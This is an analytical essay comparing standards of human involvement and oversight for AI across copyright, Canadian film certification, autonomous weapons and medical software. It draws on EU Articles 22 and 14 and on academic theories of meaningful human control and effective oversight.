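How fairly a person can be held responsible for a result also depends on when the machine requests her input. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* models the person as an "oracle", the term in the theory of computation for an outside source that an algorithm can pause to query. Her answer need not be right, but the designer can't predict it. A question to her counts as "real" only if her answer can change which results are possible.

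| Arrangement | What the person does | Example of a route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Lets the system continue or stops it | The driver accepts or rejects one route |
| Endpoint action | Answers one real question at the end, which settles the result | The driver chooses from several routes |
| Involved interaction | Answers several real questions, with computation in between | The driver says she wants to visit her sister, and her answers lead the planner to suggest a train |

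Trivial monitoring, in which the machine's result is fixed unless the person stops it, corresponds mathematically to a total function. An arrangement in which the algorithm must finish after a single answer from the person corresponds to a many-one reduction, and involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction. Involved interaction is the most powerful of the three because an algorithm that can keep consulting the same person can solve more problems than one limited to a single answer.

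People can appear more involved in a decision than they are. SCHUFA, a German company, calculated credit scores that banks used when deciding whether to lend. The banks appeared to make the final choice, but they relied so heavily on the scores that in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice treated the scoring itself as a solely automated decision.

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had trivial monitoring, in that the driver could brake or take the wheel but could not otherwise influence the software's decisions. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact. It misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds and first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver was allegedly watching her phone, so she was not blameless, but criminal and civil liability fell on her even though Uber had designed the system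 and had a poor safety culture.

### Does explaining a system make responsibility harder to assign?

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* recommends involved interaction where possible, because each real question reveals something about what the machine is doing. But involved interaction also makes it harder to tell whose choice caused a failure. Suppose a doctor and an AI exchange thirty questions and answers before settling on a harmful treatment. Each answer influenced the next question, so even a complete record may not show which exchange led to the harm. With an endpoint action, investigators can easily see who made the final choice, but may not know how the machine arrived at the options. The paper calls this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable.

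The mathematics defines the three arrangements but does not prove that claim about responsibility, which rests on a separate, informal argument. A record of thirty exchanges might show that the doctor wrongly told the AI that her patient had no allergies, and that this error determined the result. It is also easier to find out who approved an unexplained result than to show that she deserves blame for it. Under Matthias's conditions, she is responsible only if she knew what she was approving, so her responsibility can depend partly on having an explanation.

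*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of records. It argues that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that AI can make a commander more accountable by recording the information considered and the options rejected. Such records would help, but they may not show whether the commander had time to read what was on her screen.

If nobody can identify the decisive mistake, courts could still divide the cost. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* takes British asbestos cases as a model. Workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, had often breathed asbestos at several workplaces, and doctors could not tell which exposure had caused it. Judges ruled that every employer that had materially increased the risk was liable, sometimes in proportion to the time the worker had spent there. A 2006 law then let a victim claim the full amount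 from one employer, which could seek contributions from the others. Under a similar rule for AI, an injured patient could receive compensation without proving whether the developer, the hospital or the doctor caused the injury.

### When safety and accountability need different people

One person can sometimes serve both purposes, as a radiologist does if she reads each scan before seeing the AI's result and is free to disagree with it.

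The two purposes call for different people when the machine is better than the person using it. A primary care doctor would probably make IDx-DR less accurate by overruling it, and she cannot fairly be blamed for disease missed in photographs she wasn't expected to examine. She can be held responsible for giving the test to a patient it wasn't designed for, but the manufacturer is better placed to answer for the test's accuracy.

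Accuracy is also hard to judge from one patient. Simpson and Müller give the example of mefloquine, a malaria drug that can cause hallucinations. If the acceptable rate is one patient in 1,000, a single hallucinating patient does not show that the drug has exceeded it. Likewise, one missed case of eye disease is little evidence of whether a test is performing as it should, so the person responsible for its accuracy may never meet a patient.

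The captain of a ship with automatic air defences can fairly be held responsible for switching them on and for the limits she set. A sailor with half a second to approve each interception would have too little time to judge it, so he would be there mainly to take the blame.

Accountability can also justify keeping a person involved even when safety doesn't require it. Even if software predicted reoffending better than a parole board, an official would still have to explain each refusal to the prisoner. If she is meant to hear his objections too, she needs the power to reopen the case. Otherwise she can only report the software's conclusion, and has made no decision she can be held responsible for.

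## Would the same human act pass all four tests?

The standards are easier to compare if a person's behaviour stays the same and only the field changes. Suppose two people each work with an AI system.

Ines knows what her system does well and badly. She gives it detailed instructions, sets limits on what it may do and can stop it at any time. When it produces a result, she looks at it briefly and approves it unchanged.

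Tomas extensively reworks by hand whatever his system produces. He has no idea how it reaches its results, and he cannot stop it once it is running.

Each of them makes a picture, directs a film, orders a strike and diagnoses a patient. The table gives the likely results under US copyright law, the CRTC's certification policy, the December 2025 weapons draft read together with existing international humanitarian law, and the US exemption for advisory medical software.

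| Task | Ines | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Fails | Passes for his own changes |
| Funded film | Unsettled | Probably passes |
| Strike | Probably passes | Fails |
| Diagnosis | Passes | Fails |

### The image

Ines writes a page-long prompt describing a harbour at dawn and accepts the first picture the AI system generates. The U.S. Copyright Office considers AI output protected only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". In its view, her prompt supplied ideas, and the system determined what the boats look like. The Office limited this finding to current technology, and the court in *Allen v. Perlmutter* could still reject its approach. A Chinese court might be more generous, although the man who won in Beijing had adjusted his picture repeatedly, which Ines did not do.

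Tomas repaints the boats, the sky and the people on the quay. He has copyright in what he painted, if it is creative enough, but not in the generated water he left alone. He doesn't understand the system, but he doesn't need to, just as a photographer doesn't need to understand the chemistry of film. It also doesn't matter that he couldn't have stopped the generator.

### The film

Suppose Canadian actors play the leads, so only the directing is in doubt. Ines writes the dialogue and a detailed shot list, and sets limits on each scene's length and tone. The system generates the settings, chooses the takes and assembles the scenes, and she accepts its first version of each.

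She has a good claim to the screenwriter's two points, but her claim to the director's two is less certain. The CRTC wants humans to hold creative control, and it will consider this both when it awards points for jobs and when it applies its other certification criteria. But it has not said whether someone can hold that control mainly by giving instructions. Telefilm might be harder to satisfy, because it could conclude that AI was the film's main creator.

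Tomas recuts every scene, reshoots some with the actors and redraws the backgrounds. He can't stop the studio's system from generating more scenes, but he decides which ones the audience sees. That looks like creative control, so he should earn the director's points. He might not earn them if the studio could release the system's version without him.

### The strike

Ines sends a weapon to attack military radars in an empty strip of desert. The weapon may operate for forty minutes and attack four times. It shows her each radar before it fires, and she glances at the screen and approves.

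The rules on autonomous weapons are based on what a weapon can do. If the weapon could attack without her approval, it would still count as autonomous under those rules, even when she does approve the attack.

She probably passes because her limits let her judge the likely harm before launch, and because she understands the weapon and can stop it. It is less clear that the glance meets IHL's requirement that attackers do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. A glance might not be enough if civilians used similar radars nearby. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) examines this duty to verify for weapons that select their own targets, an ability it treats as central to defining an autonomous weapon.

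The Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a research paper for a member of the German parliament, accepts that people can make some legal assessments in advance, but warns that letting a weapon make decisions that depend on the situation at the time raises ethical and legal concerns. Its criteria for effective control include understanding the system and being able to predict its behaviour and intervene effectively. Ines meets these criteria better than Tomas.

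Tomas starts from a strike plan that software drafted. He moves most of the aim points, changes the route and delays the launch by an hour. The weapon then searches for targets around each point. He doesn't know what it will recognise as a target, and he can't call it back.

Like a gunner who has fired a shell, Tomas can't call his weapon back. But the gunner knows roughly where the shell will land, while Tomas can't estimate the civilian harm he is supposed to weigh. He therefore falls short of the GGE on LAWS draft, which expects those responsible to understand a weapon's limits and anticipate its effects. The draft isn't binding, so his act would be illegal only if it violated existing IHL, and states disagree about how predictable IHL requires a weapon to be.

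### The diagnosis

Ines is a doctor whose patient has had a cough for months. She tells the software which guidelines to apply and which conditions she has already ruled out. It lists possible diagnoses with the evidence for each, and she accepts the top one after a brief look.

If the software meets the FDA's other criteria, it is exempt from device regulation, because Ines can review the basis for its recommendations and has time to do so. The exemption doesn't depend on how long she actually spends reviewing it, though a court might consider that if she misdiagnosed the patient and he sued her.

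Tomas rewrites half of the software's diagnostic report. The software gives no reasons, so he can't review the basis for the parts he keeps, and the exemption does not apply however much he rewrites. The hospital may still be able to use the software if its maker complies with the device rules. If the software gave reasons, it could be exempt even if Tomas never read them.

### Why the standards don't fit on one scale

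The standards for human involvement don't fall on a single scale, although people often speak of "more" or "less" involvement as if they did. Someone who meets the strictest standard therefore might not meet the others.

Suppose such a scale exists. Let *C* be the least involvement that copyright accepts and *M* the least that the medical exemption accepts. Ines's level of involvement is *i* and Tomas's is *t*. Ines meets the medical standard but not the copyright standard, so

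*M* ≤ *i* < *C*

Tomas meets the copyright standard but not the medical one, so

*C* ≤ *t* < *M*

*C* would have to be both higher and lower than *M*, which is impossible. Comparing the strike with copyright leads to the same contradiction, but the medical comparison is firmer because it doesn't depend on a disputed draft.

Even if Allen wins and Ines's picture could qualify for copyright, the tests could still give different results if her instructions were shorter. Suppose she asks for "a harbour" and limits the system to four pictures of a certain size. A commander's limits on target type, area, time and number of attacks can be just as brief and still do much to make a strike lawful. Nobody would call such limits artistic expression. A doctor's software would also keep its exemption if her request were similarly brief.

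A person who reworks an AI system's output by hand, understands the system and can stop it might pass all four tests. She would pass each one for a different reason, so her passing would show that the standards are compatible, but not that they measure degrees of the same thing.

The table sets out those differences, using the six questions from the start.

| Question | US copyright | Canadian certification | Autonomous weapons draft | US medical exemption |
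|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | Encouraging human creativity | Canadian stories and creators' livelihoods | Lawful attacks and accountable people | Safe, effective care |
| What must the person determine? | Expressive elements | The creative work of her position | Limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks | Whether to follow the advice |
| When must she act? | While making or changing the work | During production | Mostly before launch | Between the advice and the treatment |
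| With what knowledge and power? | Power over the expression; no knowledge of the system | Creative control, which the CRTC has not defined | Understanding of the weapon's effects; timely deactivation, by her or by the weapon | Ability to review the basis for the advice and reject it |
| How does anyone prove it? | Drafts, edits and disclosure of AI material | Audited statements and other legal documents | Legal reviews, tests, training and orders | The software's design and labelling |
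| What follows from failure? | No copyright in the AI-generated parts | Lost points and perhaps no certification | Possibly an unlawful attack, with deaths and prosecutions | Device regulation for the software |

### Does the level of risk explain the differences?

Perhaps the standards differ because some activities are more dangerous than others. A military strike that goes wrong can kill a family, while a bad picture is usually harmless.

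Risk matters even when the purpose stays the same. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) seeks to protect people and support compliance with international humanitarian law, but it treats attacks on objects and attacks on people differently. It would allow autonomous weapons to attack objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, which are unlikely to become civilian before the strike.

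The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people because it struggles to imagine realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk of violating IHL. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire them. States have adopted neither the ban nor the limit on objects, but the proposals show that one purpose can support different rules at different levels of risk.

Risk cannot explain the differences between copyright and Canadian certification, because neither concerns physical danger. A French director who shoots a film in Montreal may contribute all the expression copyright could require, but the production gets no points for its director because she is not Canadian. An animated production can get a point for employing a Canadian in-betweener, even though copyright might barely protect the in-betweener's drawings.

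The standards also do not simply become more demanding as the danger rises. IDx-DR can miss a disease that causes blindness, but no clinician has to examine its photographs. Copyright requires a person to have contributed some of the expression even in a harmless AI-generated picture of a cat.

### What institutions inherit

Some details come from older rules. Under Canada's previous system, a production generally needed six points out of ten. The CRTC first proposed nine out of fifteen, then settled on 60 per cent of the points available. It changed the list of jobs but kept the same proportion.

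The Motion Picture Association of Canada wanted 51 per cent for foreign streaming services, while the broadcaster Quebecor wanted 70 per cent for everyone. Any of these thresholds could help Canadian creators, but the CRTC chose 60 per cent partly to remain consistent with the federal tax-credit office.

An institution's standard also depends on how it works. Telefilm's cultural aims are similar to the CRTC's, but it chooses which projects to fund and can ask whether a director has shown enough talent and judgement. The CRTC has to certify programmes under rules that producers can apply in advance, so counting jobs is attractive.

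According to Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the Copyright Office relies on *Feist*, the telephone directory case, in refusing to grant copyright for the effort of repeated prompting. A legislature could choose to reward that effort to encourage creative work, but the Office has to apply existing law.

### What negotiators trade away

The weapons talks are the clearest example of bargaining, because the text changed repeatedly while its stated purpose, compliance with international law, stayed the same. By December 2025, negotiators had dropped an early version of the clause on predictable and explainable weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for its return. A similar clause was back by June, and in August the ICRC listed it among the provisions that states had to keep,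 but the September report left it out again.

The purpose of the rules stayed the same in those months, but the states involved had to reach consensus, and some objected to the clause. ABC News reported that the convention's consensus rule makes agreements likely to have weak terms that every state can accept.

Bargaining can also broaden a rule by accident. Earlier drafts described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of parts. EJIL: Talk! explains that this wording excluded equipment that a weapon could work without, such as a weather station sending data to a missile battery. The September report refers instead to parts "operating together". The chair said this meant much the same while avoiding terms that delegations understood differently. But under the new wording, perhaps without anyone intending it, a sensor network that merely could help to find targets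 might count as part of a weapon. Some states might then have to review the network's legality.

Bargaining does not explain why the negotiators in Geneva were discussing predictability and deactivation. Nobody there proposed requiring a commander to redraw 60 per cent of a strike plan, because that would not help her comply with IHL. The Canadian process also involved compromise, but the unions and broadcasters pressing for different AI rules there argued about jobs, creative standards and flexibility.

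### How far the technology can be controlled

Even if copyright's purpose stays the same, better technology could allow more users to qualify as authors. If a future system let Ines determine the shape of every boat through words alone, she could become the author of the picture. The Office would still ask whether a person determined the expression.

If a music generator followed instructions so precisely that a film director could dictate every note, she might own copyright in the score as its composer. But she might not earn the CRTC's composer point, which requires the production to commission a Canadian composer. The results could differ even though her control over the software is the same, because copyright depends on where the notes came from, whereas the points system is also meant to get composers hired.

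Nor would perfect control over a drone's limits answer the dignity objection to automated killing.

### What purpose explains and what it leaves over

Purpose best explains what kind of involvement each standard requires. Copyright law requires human expression because it is meant to reward authors. Canada counts people in jobs because it wants to employ them and hear their stories. The weapons draft emphasises limits and foreseeable effects because commanders have to judge an attack before it happens. The medical exemption emphasises the reasons behind advice because a doctor is supposed to catch bad advice.

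This reasoning could become circular, because anyone can invent a purpose that fits a rule and then say the purpose explains the rule. It is better to start from purposes that the institutions have stated themselves, and to check what happens when a purpose changes or no longer applies.

The CRTC decided to stop certifying adult programmes as Canadian because it saw no need for regulatory support to keep that part of the industry economically stable. The Canadians who write, direct and edit those programmes do the same jobs as before, and the work is no riskier or harder to control. Kate Sinclaire, a producer of adult programmes, objected that the decision would harm creative workers, but she too was arguing about whom the policy should help.

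The outcome can also depend on the country, because British copyright law bases rights in computer-generated works on organising production, not on human expression. Users in London and New York could give the same system the same instructions, and perhaps only the London user would have rights in the result.

Purpose leaves many details of these standards unexplained. It gives Canada a reason to count creative jobs, but not to set the threshold at 60 per cent. It gives the weapons negotiators a reason to discuss limiting the number of attacks, but doesn't explain why they deleted that limit in September. Institutional history and bargaining explain such details better, and they help to explain why copyright rests on a statute while the weapons text is not binding.

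Risk is harder to separate from purpose, because the medical and weapons rules exist largely to prevent harm. Greater risk therefore gives regulators more reason to be strict. In copyright, it would usually be irrelevant, since a picture containing dangerously wrong medical advice can still have an author.

A standard can also have several purposes that conflict, and the principle that purpose determines the human role does not settle which one should take priority. Ines's attack on radars may satisfy IHL and leave a clear record of who was responsible. But if she attacked riflemen instead, the same limits would not satisfy opponents of automated killing.

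### Judging a weapon by who shaped its output

If a test is moved from one field to another, the wrong person can pass it. Suppose an army borrows the idea behind copyright and accepts a strike if a human shaped most of the plan. The software suggests ten aim points and Tomas moves eight of them, so he passes.

But the weapon searches the area around each point and attacks whatever it recognises as a military vehicle. Tomas doesn't know that it often mistakes buses for troop carriers. One of the points he moved is now beside a bus station, and when he notices, he can't call the weapon back.

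Ines would fail the same test, because she chose none of the individual radars and changed nothing the system proposed. An army that judged the two of them by their share of the plan would launch his weapon and ground hers, even though she knew what hers could recognise, confined it to an empty strip of desert and could switch it off.

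## Can one definition of human oversight cover every use?

The same AI model can summarise a patient's notes, draft a film script and help plan an air strike. A company that sells it to a hospital, a studio and an army would find one rule on human oversight easier to follow than three, though there are better reasons than convenience to want a single rule.

People fail in similar ways wherever they work. Radiologists and participants in simulated drone missions both deferred to bad advice, so a remedy that works in a clinic is worth trying in a command post. A common minimum would also make it harder for an industry to set itself an easy standard. Without one, some ministries and trade bodies will define oversight so loosely that a clerk who approves everything meets the definition.

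There is also a moral argument. Campaigners and diplomats developed the idea of "meaningful human control" for weapons, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that human control matters wherever life, physical integrity, freedom or privacy is at stake. They point out that a road accident or an abuse of personal data can affect someone's life as much as a military operation.

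### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their theory from the debate about free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man whose phobia stops him from going outside to help an injured stranger doesn't meet the first condition, because he sees the reason to help but can't act on it. A victim of brainwashing doesn't meet the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both conditions to people who act through machines.

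Their first condition is tracking, which means that the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. If the reasons or the facts had been different, it would have acted differently. Good results alone don't show that a system meets this condition. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but it relied on snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

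The relevant reasons can be those of someone other than the operator. For example, a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules set by a public authority, even if its passenger is in a hurry.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but regard its use as the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. No single person meets both requirements, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

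Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack or guarantees that the attack is right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both, and she is guilty partly because she is in control.

The theory suits weapons well. Munitions that search for radars in an empty desert can be quite simple and still respond to the reasons that matter, because few reasons to hold fire will arise there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists can stay under control if it has its own lane. Tracing explains why the weapons draft includes training.

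The dignity objection to automated killing is harder to accommodate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list it among the three concerns behind the idea of meaningful human control, but their conditions for such control mainly address the other two, unlawful killing and the responsibility gap.

In copyright, tracking a person's wishes is not enough to make that person the author. A portrait painter can follow a patron's wishes closely, and would change the dress from red to blue if she asked, but the patron is still not the author of the portrait. The U.S. Copyright Office did in effect test for tracking when it entered its cat prompt twice, and the system failed by producing two different pictures.

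Tracking would give the right answer only if the system responded to the user's choices about expressive details, not just to her general idea. Only copyright law can define the boundary between ideas and expression.

Tracing fits copyright even less well. An engineer who built an image generator may understand it better than anyone and accept responsibility for its effects, but she is not the author of the pictures that other people make with it.

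### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from a practical question. Oversight is effective if it achieves its objective, and they take the main objective to be reducing risk. They conclude that the person overseeing a system needs four things:

- **Causal power.** She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot might need a stop button, while someone who checks AI recommendations on university applications may only need to be able to disregard them. A stop button that doesn't work gives her no power.
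- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. She doesn't need perfect knowledge.
- **Self-control.** She can decide what to do and carry it out. If watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, she lacks this.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk.

The first three conditions together make her morally responsible, so the whole account fits into a formula: "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions".

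The formula helps to separate two purposes of the weapons rules: ensuring accountability and protecting civilians. Imagine an officer who understands his weapon, is alert and can stop it, but lets it fire on civilians out of revenge. He meets the first three conditions, so a court could fairly convict him, and his involvement could satisfy a rule that aimed only to ensure accountability. It could not satisfy a rule meant to protect civilians, because he is useless as a safeguard.

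The conditions also explain why a ship's captain can oversee automatic air defences but a sailor who has half a second per missile cannot. They are less helpful for a munition that nobody can recall, because its commander has causal power only until launch. Whether that power is "sufficient", the word Sterz and colleagues use, depends on how much could change on the ground before the munition destroys itself.

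No design can fully secure the fourth condition, good intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests or bad motives from overseeing a system badly, although more satisfying work could encourage good intentions.

The four conditions give the wrong answers when applied to copyright. A feverish poet who barely knows what she is writing and isn't trying to reduce any risk still owns her poem. Ines, who knows her system and can stop it, could meet all four conditions, but she probably has no copyright in the harbour picture it generated.

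Sterz and colleagues define human oversight, not authorship. They acknowledge that someone who started from another objective, such as accuracy, accountability or liability, might define effectiveness differently, but they see no obvious conflict between those objectives and their own account.

Oversight may still require different things for different purposes. In an experiment involving a drone crash, reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. The paper suggests that an overseer needs knowledge and real influence if her role is to prevent ethically bad outcomes. Both may matter less if her role is mainly to improve performance.

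### Article 22: did a person take part?

European Union law has two rules meant to apply across many sectors. The older is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. safeaipro's *AI human oversight* adds that people can contest an automated decision and obtain human intervention.

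The article can cover a refused loan, a rejected job application or the loss of a benefit because it sets few requirements for the human involved. Its wording requires a person to have played some part in the decision, but not to have understood the system or thought about the case. A bank might therefore hope to comply by having a clerk sign every refusal.

The SCHUFA ruling made a single definition of human oversight harder to apply because it treated a credit score itself as an automated decision. A bank employee takes part in deciding on the loan but nobody takes part in producing the score, so whether a human is involved depends on which step counts as the decision.

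The ruling discourages sham participation. But a bank that knows a score can count as a decision still has to work out what its clerk should know, how long she should spend on each case and what would justify her in disagreeing. A rule has to describe the human's job to settle those questions.

### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act tries to describe human oversight for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some used in education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. It places duties on the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and assumes that a separate deployer may use the system. The table summarises the European Commission's *Article 14*, with software that ranks job applicants as an example.

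| Clause | What it requires | What this might mean for the ranking software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | A recruiter can see and question the ranking |
| 2 | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Fewer applicants suffer discrimination |
| 3 | Measures match the system's risks, autonomy and context; the provider builds them in or identifies them for the deployer | Software that rejects people by itself needs stronger measures than software that sorts a list |
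| 4(a) | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies | She knows that it handles career breaks badly |
| 4(b) | They can remain aware of automation bias | Her training includes cases where the top candidate was a mistake |
| 4(c) | They can interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 80 is not an 80 per cent chance of success |
| 4(d) | They can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can interview someone from the bottom of the list |
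| 4(e) | They can intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | She can halt it before it sends out rejections |
| 5 | For remote biometric identification, two competent people separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it | Does not apply |

Clauses 4(a) to 4(e) resemble the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set. Understanding and interpretation give the recruiter epistemic access, and the ability to override and stop the system gives her causal power. Awareness of automation bias may help with self-control, but probably not much, because participants in the drone experiments deferred to the robot even after hearing that it could be wrong.

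Article 14 therefore comes close to a general definition of oversight, but its second clause states what oversight is for. The third clause scales the measures to risk, autonomy and context, and the fourth applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". Without the aim in the second clause, nobody could judge whether a measure was proportionate.

The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, and it does not class a program as high-risk merely because it generates pictures or film scenes. Article 14 will often apply in only one of the four fields, medicine.

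Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, applies it from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore keep using old ranking software without meeting Article 14.

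Unfinished technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on how providers manage quality, and were still developing the rest.

There is also no agreed way to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist could confirm that the recruiter has an override button, but it would take something like an experiment to show whether she presses it when the ranking is wrong.

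### A gate and a switch

The two European articles may require people in different roles. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that being part of a decision is structurally different from overseeing a system. They compare a human in the loop to a gate, because no decision takes effect without her, and a human on the loop to a switch, because the process runs unless she steps in.

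At level 5 of an older scale of automation, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives her a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. The two screens might look almost identical, but if she falls asleep, only the level 6 system will act.

Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and positioned to monitor a system and intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks it creates. On this view, Article 22 naturally reads as requiring a person to approve decisions before they take effect, and Article 14 as requiring a person who can intervene effectively. By their definition, a clerk who must approve every loan but never thinks about any of them is in the loop but isn't overseeing the system. A well-trained supervisor who can step in at any time may protect borrowers better, even though most decisions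 go through without her.

A supervisor can watch a system live, review its record each week and adjust it for the future, or set limits before it starts, as a commander does with a munition. Limits that nobody can revise are part of the system's design. Baum and Laux count setting limits in advance as oversight only if the supervisor is prepared for the role and can revise the limits based on how the system behaves.

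Lawmakers haven't kept these two roles separate. Article 14 is about oversight, but its fifth clause requires two people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, which makes them gates. Article 22 includes a switch, because someone who contests an automated decision can ask a human to change it. These clauses don't refute the distinction, since one person can hold both roles and one law can require both.

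Holding both roles can be difficult because a doctor who has to act on a system's advice all day may find it hard to step back and judge the system. Baum and Laux also describe an intensive care clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that her assessments of danger have come to match the system's. She can still override an alert, but her judgement is no longer fully independent of the system.

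Authors don't fit either role. Someone who types a prompt is a gate, since the picture wouldn't exist without her, but that doesn't make her its author.

Legal scholar Melanie Fink distinguishes human roles by whether their goal concerns output, process or accountability, Leiden University reports. A parole official, for example, might be there to correct a bad prediction, give the prisoner a proper hearing or answer for the refusal. Fink argues that oversight works best when its goals are clear in advance and match what people can do. She also notes that "human in the loop" can refer to an engineer who helps train a system, a civil servant who reviews its outputs or someone who can stop it, and that these jobs require very different things.

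All this leaves at least four possible answers to the question of whether one definition will do.

### One full definition

The most ambitious answer is that a single set of conditions, perhaps the four from Sterz and colleagues, defines adequate human involvement everywhere. This explains why sham oversight looks wrong in very different settings. An adviser at a Polish job centre whose manager forbids overrides and a sailor who has no time to think both lack something that any overseer should have. With a full definition, courts could also use rulings from other fields, so a ruling about a hospital could guide a case about a bank.

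The definition would wrongly deny the feverish poet her copyright and wrongly treat Ines as the author of her harbour picture. Its defenders can reply that authors and film directors are not overseers, and that a definition of oversight shouldn't have to cover them. That is fair, but accepting it means giving up on one definition for all four fields.

Even within a single field, such as medicine or weapons, lawmakers would have to choose what the definition is for. The vengeful officer could be an adequate overseer under a rule meant to ensure accountability, but he would be a terrible one if the rule were meant to ensure safety. If lawmakers required overseers to have fitting intentions, the officer would not count as one, even though he is the person a court would want to hold responsible.

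### A shared core with different settings

A more modest answer is to keep a few common elements, such as knowledge and the power to intervene, and let each field decide how much of each it needs. Article 14 takes this approach within its own scope. So does the theory of tracking and tracing, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe as "context- and norm-dependent". Anyone applying the theory must first decide whose reasons the system should respond to, which reasons matter and how reliably it must respond. They suggest, for example, that a service robot in healthcare should respond more to a user's distress than a service robot in a shop should.

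Under this approach, very different arrangements can satisfy the same law. The recruiter can take time to overrule a ranking, while a machine operator may need a button that stops everything immediately.

But what a shared definition requires may end up depending entirely on the setting, and two fields that share only the word "sufficient" have little in common. "Appropriate and proportionate" could excuse almost anything, as "context-appropriate" might in the weapons talks.

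Supporters can answer that a core shifts the burden of proof. Under Article 14, a provider can't declare that its context calls for no oversight. It has to design a system that people can effectively oversee, and match the measures to the risks. Lawmakers can also set a specific rule where the stakes justify it, as they did by requiring two people to confirm a biometric match. But that rule also shows the weakness of the approach. Police, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt if the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, so it may not apply in some of the places where a false match would do the most harm.

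### Several concepts under one name

Baum and Laux's distinction between gates and switches, together with Fink's three roles, suggests that "human oversight", as people commonly use the term, may cover several jobs that have little in common beyond the presence of a person. This would explain why a bank clerk can take part in every decision without overseeing any of them.

*Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, similarly finds that people expect human oversight to do three separate things: reduce errors and bias, make someone accountable, and bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances. A recruiter can become more accurate at overriding the software, for example, without showing applicants any empathy. The article concludes that the Act only partly puts these expectations into practice.

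Dividing human oversight into separate roles has drawbacks. A nurse who gives the drug that a system recommends, watches for side effects and explains the treatment to the patient's family holds three roles within ten minutes, and separate rules for each would be hard to follow. An employer might also fill only the cheapest role and call that oversight.

Baum and Laux treat the overlap as a design problem. The roles remain distinct even when one person holds them all, and an organisation can make up for that person's lack of distance by giving part of the oversight to someone else. The nurse could keep treating patients while a colleague not involved in their care reviewed the system's errors across the ward. A law that specifies which role it requires also leaves the employer less room to choose the cheapest one than a law that requires only "human oversight".

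### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, a critic of human oversight policies, doubts that clearer definitions will solve the problem. According to Sterz and colleagues' summary of his critique, there is little evidence that people working with a system reliably make better decisions than either would alone. Oversight may then legitimise a flawed system. For example, a government that could not defend letting software cut off benefits by itself can defend the same software by saying that an official reviews every case.

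Organisations often adopt AI hoping it will outperform their experts, then rely on those same experts to catch its mistakes. In an experiment that Baum and Laux cite, Green and Yiling Chen found that giving decision-makers an algorithm's risk assessments could make their decisions worse and less fair, even though the decisions were still formally theirs.

Unlike the other three answers, Green's view explains why weak oversight rules are so popular. These rules let an organisation keep its software and reassure the public with little effort. A director's credit could similarly reassure the public about a film made by software.

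This does not mean that people should withdraw. Someone who has wrongly lost her benefits is unlikely to be better off with no official left to listen to her. Sterz and colleagues also point to cases where operators did catch a system's errors, and to promising ways of dividing the work. In one, the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it; otherwise, a person picks from the set. This made the joint decisions more accurate for certain tasks.

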